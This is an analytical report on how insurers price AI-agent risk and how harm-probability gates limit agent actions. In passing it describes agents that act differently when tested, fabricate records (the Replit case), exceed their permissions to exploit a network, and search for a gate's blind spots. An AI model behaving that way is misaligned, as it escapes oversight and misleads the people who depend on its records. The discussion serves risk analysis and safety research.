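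None of these events was a severe test. In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated the 1-in-250-year insured loss in the United States at $30bn, ten times the loss from NotPetya. Many cyber policies also exclude catastrophic attacks or limit what the insurer will pay for them. The industry's profits are good evidence that it can price ordinary cyber claims in total, but much weaker evidence that it can price rare attacks that hit many customers at once. Insurers of AI agents worry most about that kind of loss.

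### Pandemics

COVID-19 hit several kinds of insurer at once, and those with a model of pandemics did much better. Life insurers did fairly well. They plan for epidemics using historical data and models of how disease spreads, and European rules require them to hold capital for one. This combines an estimated loss with a survival constraint, as an averaging insurer would.

Insurers that covered businesses for lost income fared much worse. They had not foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Insurers use exclusions to bound their losses. Many thought theirs applied to pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not exclude these claims.

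The Chinese case is harder to excuse, because COVID was already widespread when the insurers set their prices. In 2021 and 2022, major property insurers sold one-year policies that paid 20,000 yuan if the customer caught COVID. Pang reports that they charged 69 yuan. Infections surged at the end of 2022. The resulting claims put insurers in severe financial difficulty, and some refused to pay.

Even with no expenses, a premium of 69 yuan covers claims only if no more than 0.345% of customers claim, or about 1 in 290. Suppose an insurer had considered just two models. In the first, China kept its strict controls and almost nobody became infected. In the second, China ended them and half of the insurer's customers became infected within the year. The insurer could break even on average only if the second model had a weight below 0.7%. If that model proved right, claims would be about 145 times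 the premiums.

The insurers probably never listed the second model, since anyone who had would very likely have given it more weight. They probably extrapolated from the low infection rates under the controls, much as hurricane insurers had extrapolated from two quiet decades.

### Do insurers ignore new risks and then overreact?

The evidence that insurers ignore a danger they have not seen is stronger than the evidence that they overreact when it causes a loss, though accounts of these episodes commonly claim both.

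| Risk | Before the main loss | After it | Closest rule before the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Pooled cover with a firm limit | Members kept more of the risk | Worst case for large accidents |
| Hurricanes | Prices based on two quiet decades | Several models, often blended | One model |
| Terrorism | Free cover | Exclusions and steep price rises | No model |
| Cyber policies | Premiums well above claims, with limits | Little change after NotPetya | Averaging, with exclusions for the worst |
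| Pandemics, life insurers | Capital held for epidemics | No great shock | Averaging with a survival constraint |
| COVID policies in China | 69 yuan for a 20,000-yuan payment | Some insurers refused to pay | One model |

Terrorism is the only clear case of insurers ignoring a risk until a ruinous loss made them careful. Insurers were cautious from the start about nuclear risks, leaking tanks and earthquakes. Kunreuther and colleagues noted in 1993 that earthquake insurance had been profitable so far, yet most insurers were reluctant to sell it widely because one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

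Trout's explanation for the differences is that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even when the probability is uncertain, but fail when a risk has not occurred to them. This fits terrorism and the lockdowns but not Andrew or the Chinese policies, since the insurers knew about hurricanes and had written COVID into the contract. They missed a change in conditions that would make recent experience a bad guide. An insurer of AI agents could easily make the same mistake by setting its price from a few good years with older agents, even if it knows exactly which failure it is covering.

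Insurers also distinguish between kinds of missing knowledge. In interviews, reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would probably cover a risk that was merely unfamiliar or whose probability experts disagreed about, though perhaps at a higher price. They tended to refuse at any price if they thought they had not been told something important, or if they couldn't judge the quality of the information. Insurers fear that the customers most eager to buy know something bad about their own risk. Officials estimated that at least a quarter of underground tanks were leaking, and an insurer could not tell which ones without an inspection. Insurers may also refuse to cover an AI company that withholds its test results, even if its agent is safe.

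These episodes are better evidence of how insurers fail than of how often. They may exaggerate how often insurers ignore risks, because people study the cases that ended in large losses. When insurers covered a danger for free and it never materialised, nobody wrote a history of it. When they refused to cover a danger that was small, there were no claims to reveal the mistake.

### What premiums cannot reveal

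Even a precise record of premiums would not show which rule an insurer had used, because a major loss destroys capital as well as changing beliefs. Suppose an insurer has $1bn of capital and collects $3bn a year in premiums. Kunreuther and colleagues report that US regulators might look more closely at a company whose premiums exceeded three times its capital. If the insurer loses $400m, it has to cut its premiums to $1.8bn or find new capital to stay within that ratio. It may drop 40% of its business without changing its estimate of any risk.

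An insurer short of capital would probably raise prices or withdraw cover first for the risks that are hardest to estimate. Research cited by Kunreuther and colleagues suggests that capital shortages affect those risks most. An insurer that dislikes ambiguity would do the same, so disputed risks could become expensive or unavailable first for either reason. The fall in cyber premiums after 2021 is consistent with a temporary capital shortage, but premiums may also have fallen because customers had improved their security.

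Waiting for capital to recover may not separate the two effects. In Pang's simulated market, a full cycle of rising and falling prices takes about 9.6 years on average when insurers trust their model of losses, and about 26 years when they distrust it. A record of 30 or 40 years would contain fewer than two of the longer cycles, too few to tell a cycle from a permanent change in caution.

Competition can lead an insurer to charge too little to win customers, or to add a margin because it fears the winner's curse. Managers may also be more cautious than their shareholders would like, since a bankruptcy can end their careers. In France, regulators set a national rate for terrorism cover, so the price there shows little about any insurer's beliefs.

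A low premium may also just mean that the policy covers little. In the worked case, an insurer that capped its payment at $20m per failure could charge a fifth of the $2.86m premium, or about $0.57m, while being just as worried about High. The firm would bear the other $80m of each failure. Anyone comparing premiums therefore has to compare limits and exclusions as well.

Separating an insurer's beliefs from its caution would require quotes from the same insurer on the same day for two risks with the same average probability, one with agreed estimates and one with disputed estimates. The surveys collected such quotes, but with no real money at stake, and insurers rarely face such a choice in the market. A regulator could instead ask an insurer to disclose the weights it put on its models, the capital the policy requires and any extra charge for ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend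 a similar disclosure within insurance companies, with actuaries telling underwriters how much they had already added for ambiguity.

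## What insurers now charge and refuse for AI agents

As of late 2026, insurers have not priced most of the AI agent risk they carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in March more than 90% of their exposure to agents came from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Recamara (2026), in *What the Gemini and Claude hacking incidents mean for cyber insurers*, cites a similar industry finding. Insurers call such coverage silent cover, by analogy with silent cyber. They set the premiums on these policies with other risks in mind, so we can't infer from those premiums how risky they think agents are.

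### What the older policies cover

Silent cover is unreliable because each kind of policy pays only after a certain kind of event. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) compares the policies a firm might turn to.

| Policy | What usually triggers it | How an agent's failure could fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A breach of security or privacy | The agent makes a costly error without any breach |
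| Technology errors and omissions | Faulty technology or services that cost a client money | The wording may not say whether an AI's invented answers count |
| General liability | Injury or physical damage | The loss is purely financial |
| Standalone AI liability | An AI error that harms someone else | The firm's own losses may need separate cover |
| Performance warranty | An AI system misses an agreed score | The payment may not match the loss |

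In an example from Rooprai and Saini's August 2026 report for Reuters, a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits a flaw itself, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. Because there is no hacker and the company granted the access, a policy that requires an intrusion might not pay.

### The exclusions of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This definition covers both a program that drafts emails and an agent that moves money, although the two carry very different risks.

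Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. However, general liability insurance mostly covers injuries and physical damage, so it was never the main protection for a firm worried about a deleted database.

Cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing cover applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Rooprai and Saini, although companies including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their wording. QBE still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Competition may be part of the reason insurers have mostly avoided exclusions. S&P Global describes lower prices and broad cover in the cyber market even as claims become more frequent and more expensive, so an insurer that added a sweeping exclusion could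 lose customers.

Some cyber executives are discussing narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI system causes losses at many organisations. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not class as a cyber event.

### What explicit cover costs

A few insurers sell policies that name AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* counted 14 such products and add-ons by May 2026 and found that insurers were specialising. Munich Re emphasises AI systems whose performance declines, Armilla emphasises false outputs and general AI liability, and Coalition emphasises deepfakes. These findings describe what insurers advertise, and their contracts may cover less.

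PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing the news site The Information, reports that standalone policies have coverage limits of $2m to $50m and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Outsiders cannot calculate from these ranges what insurers charge for a given risk, because the ranges do not match premiums to limits, types of agent or exclusions, and the full wording of standalone policies is not readily available, according to Zhu.

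As a rough comparison, suppose the largest limit, $50m, costs $500,000 a year. Even with no expenses, that premium covers expected claims only if the annual chance of a full payout is 1% or less. In the worked case, an insurer that kept its three models separate would charge $1.43m for the same limit. Actual insurers may have better evidence than this invented firm, or may exclude the failures that worry it most.

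A limit on cover also leaves the firm with part of the ambiguity about which model is right. With full cover at $2.86m, the firm gains $0.14m from stopping the reviews under every model. With $50m of cover at $1.43m, it still bears $50m of any failure. Stopping the reviews then has an expected gain of $0.89m if the firm averages the models, more than with full cover, but an expected loss of $3.43m if High is right. A firm that plans for the worst model would therefore stop the reviews if it had full cover, but keep them with the $50m of cover now on sale.

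### Pricing without a loss record

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but agents change too quickly for that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims may come from a very different product. According to Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, pricing is also difficult because agents leave little record of what they did and why, and do not always behave the same way twice.

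*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes this formula:

$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{usage} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{shared-loss loading}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The first three terms give the expected loss. The insurer estimates severity from the cost of similar human errors and by hiring testers to see how much damage they can get the agent to do. It estimates probability by running the agent on ordinary tasks and counting failures. Usage measures how much work the agent does. The next two terms adjust for the system's safeguards and for the customer's industry, and the last allows for failures that hit many customers at once.

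The formula uses a single probability, so the insurer has to settle the disagreement between models before applying it. Tests are an unreliable way to estimate that probability if agents behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. The insurer also has to calculate the final loading separately. In the worked case, it would have to multiply the expected loss by 2.1 if the firms' agents failed independently within each model, and by 8.4 if one fault could hit all 100 firms.

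Audits against a published standard can supply some of the missing evidence, though standards differ in how much they require. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares how four standards treat false outputs. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention them. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards and requires outside tests for certification. The paper's lead author, Trout, works for the company that maintains AIUC-1 and so has a stake in the comparison. If a customer has let its certificate lapse, the insurer also has grounds to dispute a claim.

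Zhu would have insurers start from scenarios. The insurer lists what the agent is permitted to do, checks the controls on it, describes how the agent could cause a loss, and estimates the cost of each scenario from comparable claims in other kinds of insurance. It then identifies which customers depend on the same suppliers. Permissions matter more than the customer's revenue in this approach, because the same AI system is far more dangerous when it has access to payments than when it drafts documents for a person to check. Zhu argues that insurers cannot wait for a full claims record, because by then customers' expectations and the shape of the market may already be fixed.

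### Premiums from an agent's logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes trace-economic underwriting, a method that prices cover from logs of an agent's actions, or traces. The insured unit is one customer's task and the trace of how the agent did it. A program sorts each action by type, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying, then scores it on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

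The method combines these scores into a probability of a claim, *p*, and calculates the expected claim as

$$L = p\,v\,(1-\rho)\,E\big[\min(\max(S-D,\,0),\,C)\big]$$

Here *v* reflects how well the log shows that the agent's action caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer keeps, *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the limit. Suppose an agent is about to delete some records, with a 2% chance of causing a $500,000 loss. If *v* is 0.9, the customer keeps no share, the deductible is $50,000 and the limit is $300,000, the expected claim is $5,400. If a $200 review would reduce that by 80%, or $4,320, the method calls for one.

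The paper tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, while pricing from traces cut this to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. A flat price can drive low-risk customers away and force the insurer to charge the rest more. If half the customers have an expected claim of $1,000 and half $21,000, a flat price of $11,000 drives away the lower-risk half, and the insurer has to raise the price to $21,000.

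Only stopping or reviewing risky actions reduced the damage; better prices did not. It cut the average of the worst 5% of losses on the real traces by 72%. The method reviewed 18.8% of tasks, whereas a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% for the same protection.

These results are weaker evidence about prices than they appear. No public claims records exist for agents, so the paper calculated the losses with its own rules, and the small pricing error partly reflects the method's ability to reproduce those rules. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 labels but could not confirm the dollar amounts. On another set of 5,000 real traces, the risk score ranked a bad run above a good one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper presents the results as a comparison of policies, not as final insurance rates.

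Its premium formula also has a problem with rare failures:

$$P = (1+\theta)\,E[L] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{95}(L)$$

CVaR₉₅ is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and θ and λ set the loadings. If a loss of fixed size has less than a 5% chance of occurring, its CVaR₉₅ is 20 times its expected loss, so the formula multiplies the expected loss by the same number whether customers' failures are independent or shared. With θ at zero and λ at 0.3, one of the values tested, the premium in the worked case would be $9.5m, which no firm would pay to save $3m.

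Logs may be more useful for deciding between models. When an agent gets an impossible task, it exceeds its permissions 50% of the time under High and 5% under Middle. With 20 such tasks a year, High predicts about ten violations and Middle about one. If a complete log showed just one, High's weight would fall from 10% to less than 0.001%, whereas a year without a severe failure would lower it only to 9.1%. This works only if someone can recognise the violations in the logs and the agent does not hide them.

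The evidence would also apply only to similar work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proves that an insurer needs more data to price accurately as the number of trace features it has to consider grows. A defined role, with fixed tasks and permissions, keeps that number manageable. The paper concludes that an insurer can cover an agent in such a role but not a general-purpose agent free to do anything.

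### When many customers depend on one AI system

Logs from 100 firms are not independent evidence of safety if all the firms' agents run on the same AI system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for AI systems that businesses build on. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, then withdrew it within about a week. A similar change that made agents careless with data could affect thousands of customers before anyone noticed.

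*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows that an insurer cannot remove this danger by selling more policies. Some businesses keep a second developer's AI system as a backup, which helps when the main system stops working but is little use once an agent has deleted something. Insurers mostly protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding losses caused by faults in the underlying AI system. Without detailed logs, it is often impossible to tell such a fault from a customer's configuration error, so the exclusion can move the uncertainty from setting the price to settling the claim. It may also remove the cover the customer most wanted. In the worked case, High is frightening because the agent is more willing to overstep, and an insurer could argue that this is a fault in the underlying system.

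### Catastrophes beyond private insurance

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50bn and almost none above that. The larger catastrophes include attacks with biological weapons designed with AI's help and the loss of human control over an AI system. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists what private insurance normally requires, including losses that are largely independent of one another, a maximum loss that insurers can bound, probabilities they can assess and a premium customers can afford. The larger catastrophes might meet none of these requirements. No insurance can compensate anyone for human extinction, though covering smaller disasters with similar causes might encourage precautions against it.

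One proposed remedy is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, in this case the main AI developers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of causing $100bn in damage. The chance that at least one does is about 3%, so a mutual would need $100bn in capital to survive the year with 99.5% confidence. It would not need to cover a second disaster in the same year, because the chance of two is only about 0.03%. Each developer would therefore supply about $33bn instead of the $100bn it would need alone. At a 10% cost of capital, each would pay a premium of about $4.3bn a year, including $1bn for expected losses. The saving would disappear if a single flaw could affect all three.

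A mutual could raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their principal if the disaster happens. Because investors must put up the full amount in advance, this capital is expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Above these layers, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a government backstop like the one for nuclear power. Even without one, governments would probably have to help after a huge disaster, so developers may already count on a free rescue. A formal backstop would let the government charge for its help and require security measures in return.

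### Would compulsory cover make AI safer?

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm only under certain conditions, and one is that something is already making developers less careful than they should be. For instance, a company with $50bn in assets cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to prevent damage beyond $50bn. Competition can also push companies to release products early, and they may underfund safety research because rivals benefit from it without paying.

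Cover worsens these problems because insured companies have less to lose from an accident, so the insurer has to reduce them by more than the cover adds to them. It can do this by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more, refusing the worst, and paying for safety research. Trout thinks this works best for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company whose product harms its own buyers already risks losing sales.

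Trout therefore recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through one specialised mutual, rather than imposing a broad requirement that covers routine losses. Trout would also bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk and control its own inspections.

Critics of such schemes point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or helped customers hide evidence instead of preventing harm. A single mutual insurer would avoid price competition, but its owners would still share an interest in low premiums and lenient inspections. Trout also considers the objections that nobody can price these risks, that insurers would lobby for their own interests, and that compulsory insurance would crowd out direct regulation.

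The pricing objection seems the most serious. Nuclear insurers did set cautious premiums with little data, but reactors change far more slowly than AI systems. If the three developers' chance of disaster were 0.1% each instead of 1%, the mutual's 1-in-200 limit would require no capital for the $100bn loss, because the chance of any disaster would be only 0.3%, below the 0.5% threshold. A tenfold disagreement about the probability could therefore change the mutual's required capital from $100bn to nothing. A regulator would do better to set the amount of capital directly, based on the size of the disaster it wants covered, and leave the mutual to inspect its members and divide the cost among them.

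Compulsory cover would also mean that an insurer's refusal blocks a product's release, whereas a developer that cannot get voluntary cover can still release its product. The insurer's choice of rule for handling disputed models would then become a matter of public policy.

### Is exclusion a worst-case rule?

In the worked case, an insurer that planned for High would charge $10m, far more than the firm would pay, so it would in effect refuse cover. An insurer that was only waiting for better data would also refuse, and one that knew the exact probability might refuse too if it feared a shared fault.

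Insurers seem to have added broad AI exclusions to general liability policies more to remove cover they had never priced than to guard against the worst an agent could do. An insurer planning for the worst case would have little reason to exclude a program that drafts emails in the same clause as a more dangerous agent. It would also be unlikely to leave its other policies covering AI losses simply because they don't mention AI. The exclusions give insurers time to learn, but they are a poor way to use it, because an insurer that refuses every AI claim collects no claims data. A policy with a low limit would cap the insurer's loss and still produce that data.

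Insurers have a stronger reason to exclude faults shared by many customers, and better data alone will not remove it. An insurer that must limit its risk of insolvency can justify these exclusions even if it averages its models' estimates and is not averse to ambiguity. It could relax the exclusions if customers spread their work across AI systems that fail for different reasons, or if someone else agreed to pay for the largest losses.

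The refusal to cover catastrophes above $50bn comes closest to a worst-case rule, because the insurer decides almost entirely on the possible size of the loss rather than its probability. But an insurer with far less than $50bn could not pay such a claim whatever rule it used. A customer could find out whether a particular exclusion reflects caution about the models by asking the insurer what test result would persuade it to offer cover, and at what price.

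## Setting a limit on what an AI agent may do

Insurance pays for harm after it happens. To prevent harm, a firm can check its agent's proposed actions with a gate, a program that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on how much caution is worthwhile. The firm also needs a rule for combining models that disagree.

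*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate that combines several tests for agents that rely on stored information. An action may proceed only if its expected loss and its probability of serious harm are both below set limits and acting costs no more than abstaining. Suppose the firm in the worked case averages its models and uses such a gate to decide whether to stop the reviews. Stopping has an expected loss of $1.36m, less than the $3m the firm gives up by keeping them. But the average chance of a severe failure is 1.36%, so the gate blocks this if the firm accepts at most a 1% chance.

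A limit on each action does not by itself limit the harm from a year of actions. An agent that takes 1,000 risky actions a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a severe failure, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. To keep the yearly chance below 3%, the gate would have to refuse any action with a risk above about 0.003%. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore measures harm over the agent's whole run. This catches an agent that reads private data at one step and sends it to an outsider much later, a leak that a per-step average could miss because many harmless steps would dilute the harmful one.

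A strict limit blocks many harmless actions when the gate cannot tell them from harmful ones. Suppose 10% of actions of some kind are harmful and the firm accepts harm in at most 1% of cases. By the argument in *G-CARB*, the gate can let through at most 10% of these actions, so it has to refuse at least 90% of the harmless ones.

Estimates that are right on average do not solve this problem. Simeone points out that a forecaster can ignore everything about a case and still be calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. If 1.36% of actions were harmful, a gate that estimated a 1.36% risk for every action would be calibrated. But it would be useless, because it would permit every action if the threshold were 3% and none if it were 1%.

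### The highest credible probability of harm

An average of the models' probabilities of harm can also be far too low if the true model has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the others can outvote that member. If it instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot be higher. But one far-fetched theory could then block every action, so the paper's rule drops theories that have too little weight given the evidence.

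To apply the rule, put the models in order of their current weights, *w*₁ being the largest. With a cut-off *c*, keep model *n* if

$$w_n \ge c\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

The gate then uses the highest probability of harm among the models it has kept. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than this figure, at any time or for any action. They call the result a harm probability bound. It requires

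$$c < \delta\,\pi_{\text{true}}$$

where π is the weight that the true model had before any evidence arrived. The true model must therefore be on the list. Since nobody knows which model it is, the firm can play safe by using the smallest starting weight. In the worked case that is High's 0.1, so 95% confidence needs a cut-off just under 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true model's weight. If High is true, this number starts at 1/0.1, or 10. Each new result multiplies it by the probability that the weighted average of the models gave that result, divided by the probability that High gave it. This ratio averages at most 1 when High is true, so the number does not rise on average. Since the number is also always positive, it has at most a 10/200 chance, or 5%, of ever reaching 200, the value at which High's weight has fallen to 0.005.

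The earlier *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent with similar caution built in. The agent plans for the worst of a set of models and can hand a decision to a mentor. If the set is large enough, the agent has a high probability of never causing an unprecedented event. It also comes to perform at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. A firm that reviews its agent's work for a long period before letting it work alone is hoping for the same progression.

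### Removing a model with evidence

At first the firm keeps all three models, so the harm probability bound is 10%, and a gate with a 3% threshold blocks the agent from working unreviewed. Each year of unreviewed work without a severe failure then reduces the weight on High.

| Failure-free years | Weight on High | Average probability | Harm probability bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.36% | 10% |
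| 1 | 9.1% | 1.27% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 0.75% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.52% | 0.40% | 10% |
| 31 | 0.47% | 0.39% | 1% |

After 31 independent, failure-free years, High's weight is below the cut-off and the bound falls to 1%. If High were true, the chance of such a run would be 3.8%, which is within the 5% risk of error that the firm accepted. The 31st year changes the decision although it adds very little evidence. A longer list, with several models between Middle and High, would make the bound fall in smaller steps. With one severe failure, the firm would need about 65 failure-free years to drop High.

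Thirty-one firms can supply the 31 years in a single year if their agents are comparable and fail independently. But the firms would have to run those agents without review, and if High is right, they should expect about three severe failures, costing $310m in total.

It is much easier to get evidence from the agent's logs because, under High, the agent oversteps on half of the tasks it cannot finish within its permissions. If it stayed within its permissions on five such tasks in a row, High's weight would fall to about 0.45%, and the firm could drop it. The firm could collect this evidence while keeping the reviews in place. This would rule out only one way of reaching a 10% failure rate. A model in which the agent rarely oversteps but the monitor always misses it would still fit those results, and should also be on the list.

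Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent data from a source that never changes. For this bound, the gate multiplies each model's weight by its probability of harm and uses the model with the largest product. Given enough data, that model's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. In the worked case, the gate would switch from High to Middle after only 13 failure-free years. But High would produce such a record about 25% of the time, and the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. For a decision as serious as stopping the reviews, the slower rule seems better.

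### What breaks the guarantee

The 31-year calculation fails if the exposures are not independent. Suppose all 31 firms use the same AI system and a single fault would hit all of them or none. Under High, the chance of a year without failures is then 90%, however many firms take part. High's weight falls only to 9.1%, the same as after one year at a single firm.

Updating the agent causes a similar problem. A record of last year's version is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike. The theorem allows for agents that change over time, but the list has to include a model that describes the change correctly.

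Tests provide less evidence about an agent that can recognise them. In one possible model, the agent is as safe as in Middle when someone is watching and as dangerous as in High otherwise. Passing tests does not change this model's weight relative to Middle. If this model starts with enough weight to stay on the list, the bound stays at 10%. If the firm leaves it off, the bound can fall to 1% while the danger remains. To distinguish this model from Middle, the firm would need evidence that the agent cannot tell when someone is watching, or records of work that the agent had no reason to think anyone would check.

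A list that omits the true model can mislead the firm even when the agent behaves consistently. If the true failure rate is 5% a year, the agent has a 20% chance of going 31 years without a failure. The firm would then drop High and treat 1% as the highest credible rate, and its 95% confidence would not account for the mistake. In other cases the weights never settle. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the list has only two models, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The weights swing forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

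In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider it implausible that the truth is ever on the list, since the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. This objection is weaker for a firm that only needs a failure rate, because a list with many rates between 0.1% and 10% would probably include one close enough to the truth. But each extra model leaves less starting weight for the others. Protecting a model that starts with 1% of the weight requires a cut-off below 0.0005, which makes every other pessimistic model harder to remove.

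Finally, the firm sees only the harm that somebody records. As long as the records are accurate, a model of harm and a model of recorded harm make the same predictions, so the firm can't tell from the evidence which is right. With a low enough cut-off, the gate will probably keep both models. If the true model counts tampering with the records as harm, the gate can then refuse the agent's first attempt to tamper. This protection is useful because agents can fabricate records, as the Replit agent did.

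### Tests in simulated worlds

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a small game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Every action has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of its features that belong to a hidden valuable set. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible sets and learns from the rewards it gets. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and the agent dies. The actions with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, as when a firm's profits conflict with safety.

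The researchers ran 10,000 episodes to compare gates that refuse risky actions. One gate averaged the models, one used the highest credible probability, and one used the true model, which would not be known in practice. The second gate's results depended heavily on its cut-off for credibility. With a cut-off close to 0, it kept so many models that it refused almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cut-off close to 1, it rarely refused anything and the agent often died. An intermediate cut-off did about as well as averaging, with slightly better results in some settings and worse in others. Even the gate that used the true model allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of killing the agent.

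The agent seems to have done well only when the gate had no useful guarantee. Each of the 1,024 models starts with a weight of about 0.001, so 95% confidence needs a cut-off below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a middling cut-off is presumably far higher than that. With large cut-offs, the gate also usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. In this toy setting, the truth is always on the list and a computer can update every weight exactly, but a gate for a real agent would have neither advantage.

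*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to averaging. It proposes an AI system that only makes predictions, and a gate that checks them. The gate withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with saying nothing. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of harm and the probability of no harm. Going from 0.1% to 1% raises them by 2.3, while going from 30% to 31% raises them by only 0.05, so the gate is especially strict about answers that make a rare harm more likely. The threshold includes a margin for prediction errors. But the design assumes that saying nothing is safe, which may be false for an agent halfway through moving a database. It also leaves open whether the averaged prediction would account for the relevant dangers.

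Aryal and colleagues tested an agent based on a theory called infra-Bayesianism, which averages over possibilities when it has grounds for weighting them and plans for the worst when it has none. The agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the 70% option also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. Unlike the ordinary Bayesian agents in the test, the infra-Bayesian agent puts no weights on the two kinds of world.

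| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose weights were badly wrong, but no better than one whose weights were right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret in a typical run. The published figures imply runs of about 100 choices and a trap that triggers about 1% of the time. If we ignore what the agents learn during a run, always avoiding the higher-reward option is worthwhile when more than about 4% of worlds are risky. Someone who is confident that the share is well below 4% should therefore average over the two kinds of world.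 The experiment tested only wrong weights, not a missing model, because every agent's list included both kinds of world.

Another approach is to discard models that fit the data badly, without giving any model a starting weight. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the models whose fit to the data is above a set fraction of the best model's. With a fraction of 5%, the firm in the worked case would drop High after 29 failure-free years, whatever weight High had started with. The remaining models form a credal set, another name for an ambiguity set.

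In one test, a simulated car had to reach its destination by a long detour or a shortcut through three hazardous squares. The shortcut was better on average but caused a crash in about 27% of drives. The agents planned from a fixed set of past observations. An agent that maximised its average result always took the shortcut. An agent that tried to avoid the worst outcomes but relied on its best estimate of the risk took the shortcut until the data included a crash. The agent with the credal set never crashed, however few observations it had. With a 5% fraction, ten safe crossings of a square would still leave crash probabilities of up to 26% in the credal set.

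The shortcut was designed to mislead, so caution could only help in this test. Löhr and colleagues also tried their method on medical images with five levels of artificial corruption. The average of the worst losses was as low as or lower than with the rival methods they tested. The method's average performance was slightly worse on lightly corrupted images but better on badly corrupted ones. In a related test, its credal sets grew much larger as the images became less like the training data, whereas those from other methods barely grew. A gate needs the same ability to reflect greater uncertainty when a firm updates its agent or gives it unfamiliar work.

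### When the agent searches for the gate's mistakes

In most of these tests, nothing was trying to get past the gate. Bengio and colleagues had already asked in 2024 how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes will tend to find the cases where the gate is wrong, even if the gate is right about most actions.

Evidence on this comes from chatbot training, where developers use reward models, programs that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and training can lead a chatbot to produce answers that score well only because of those mistakes. To reduce the damage, researchers combine several reward models, using much the same rules as for rival models of risk. They take the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the reward models.

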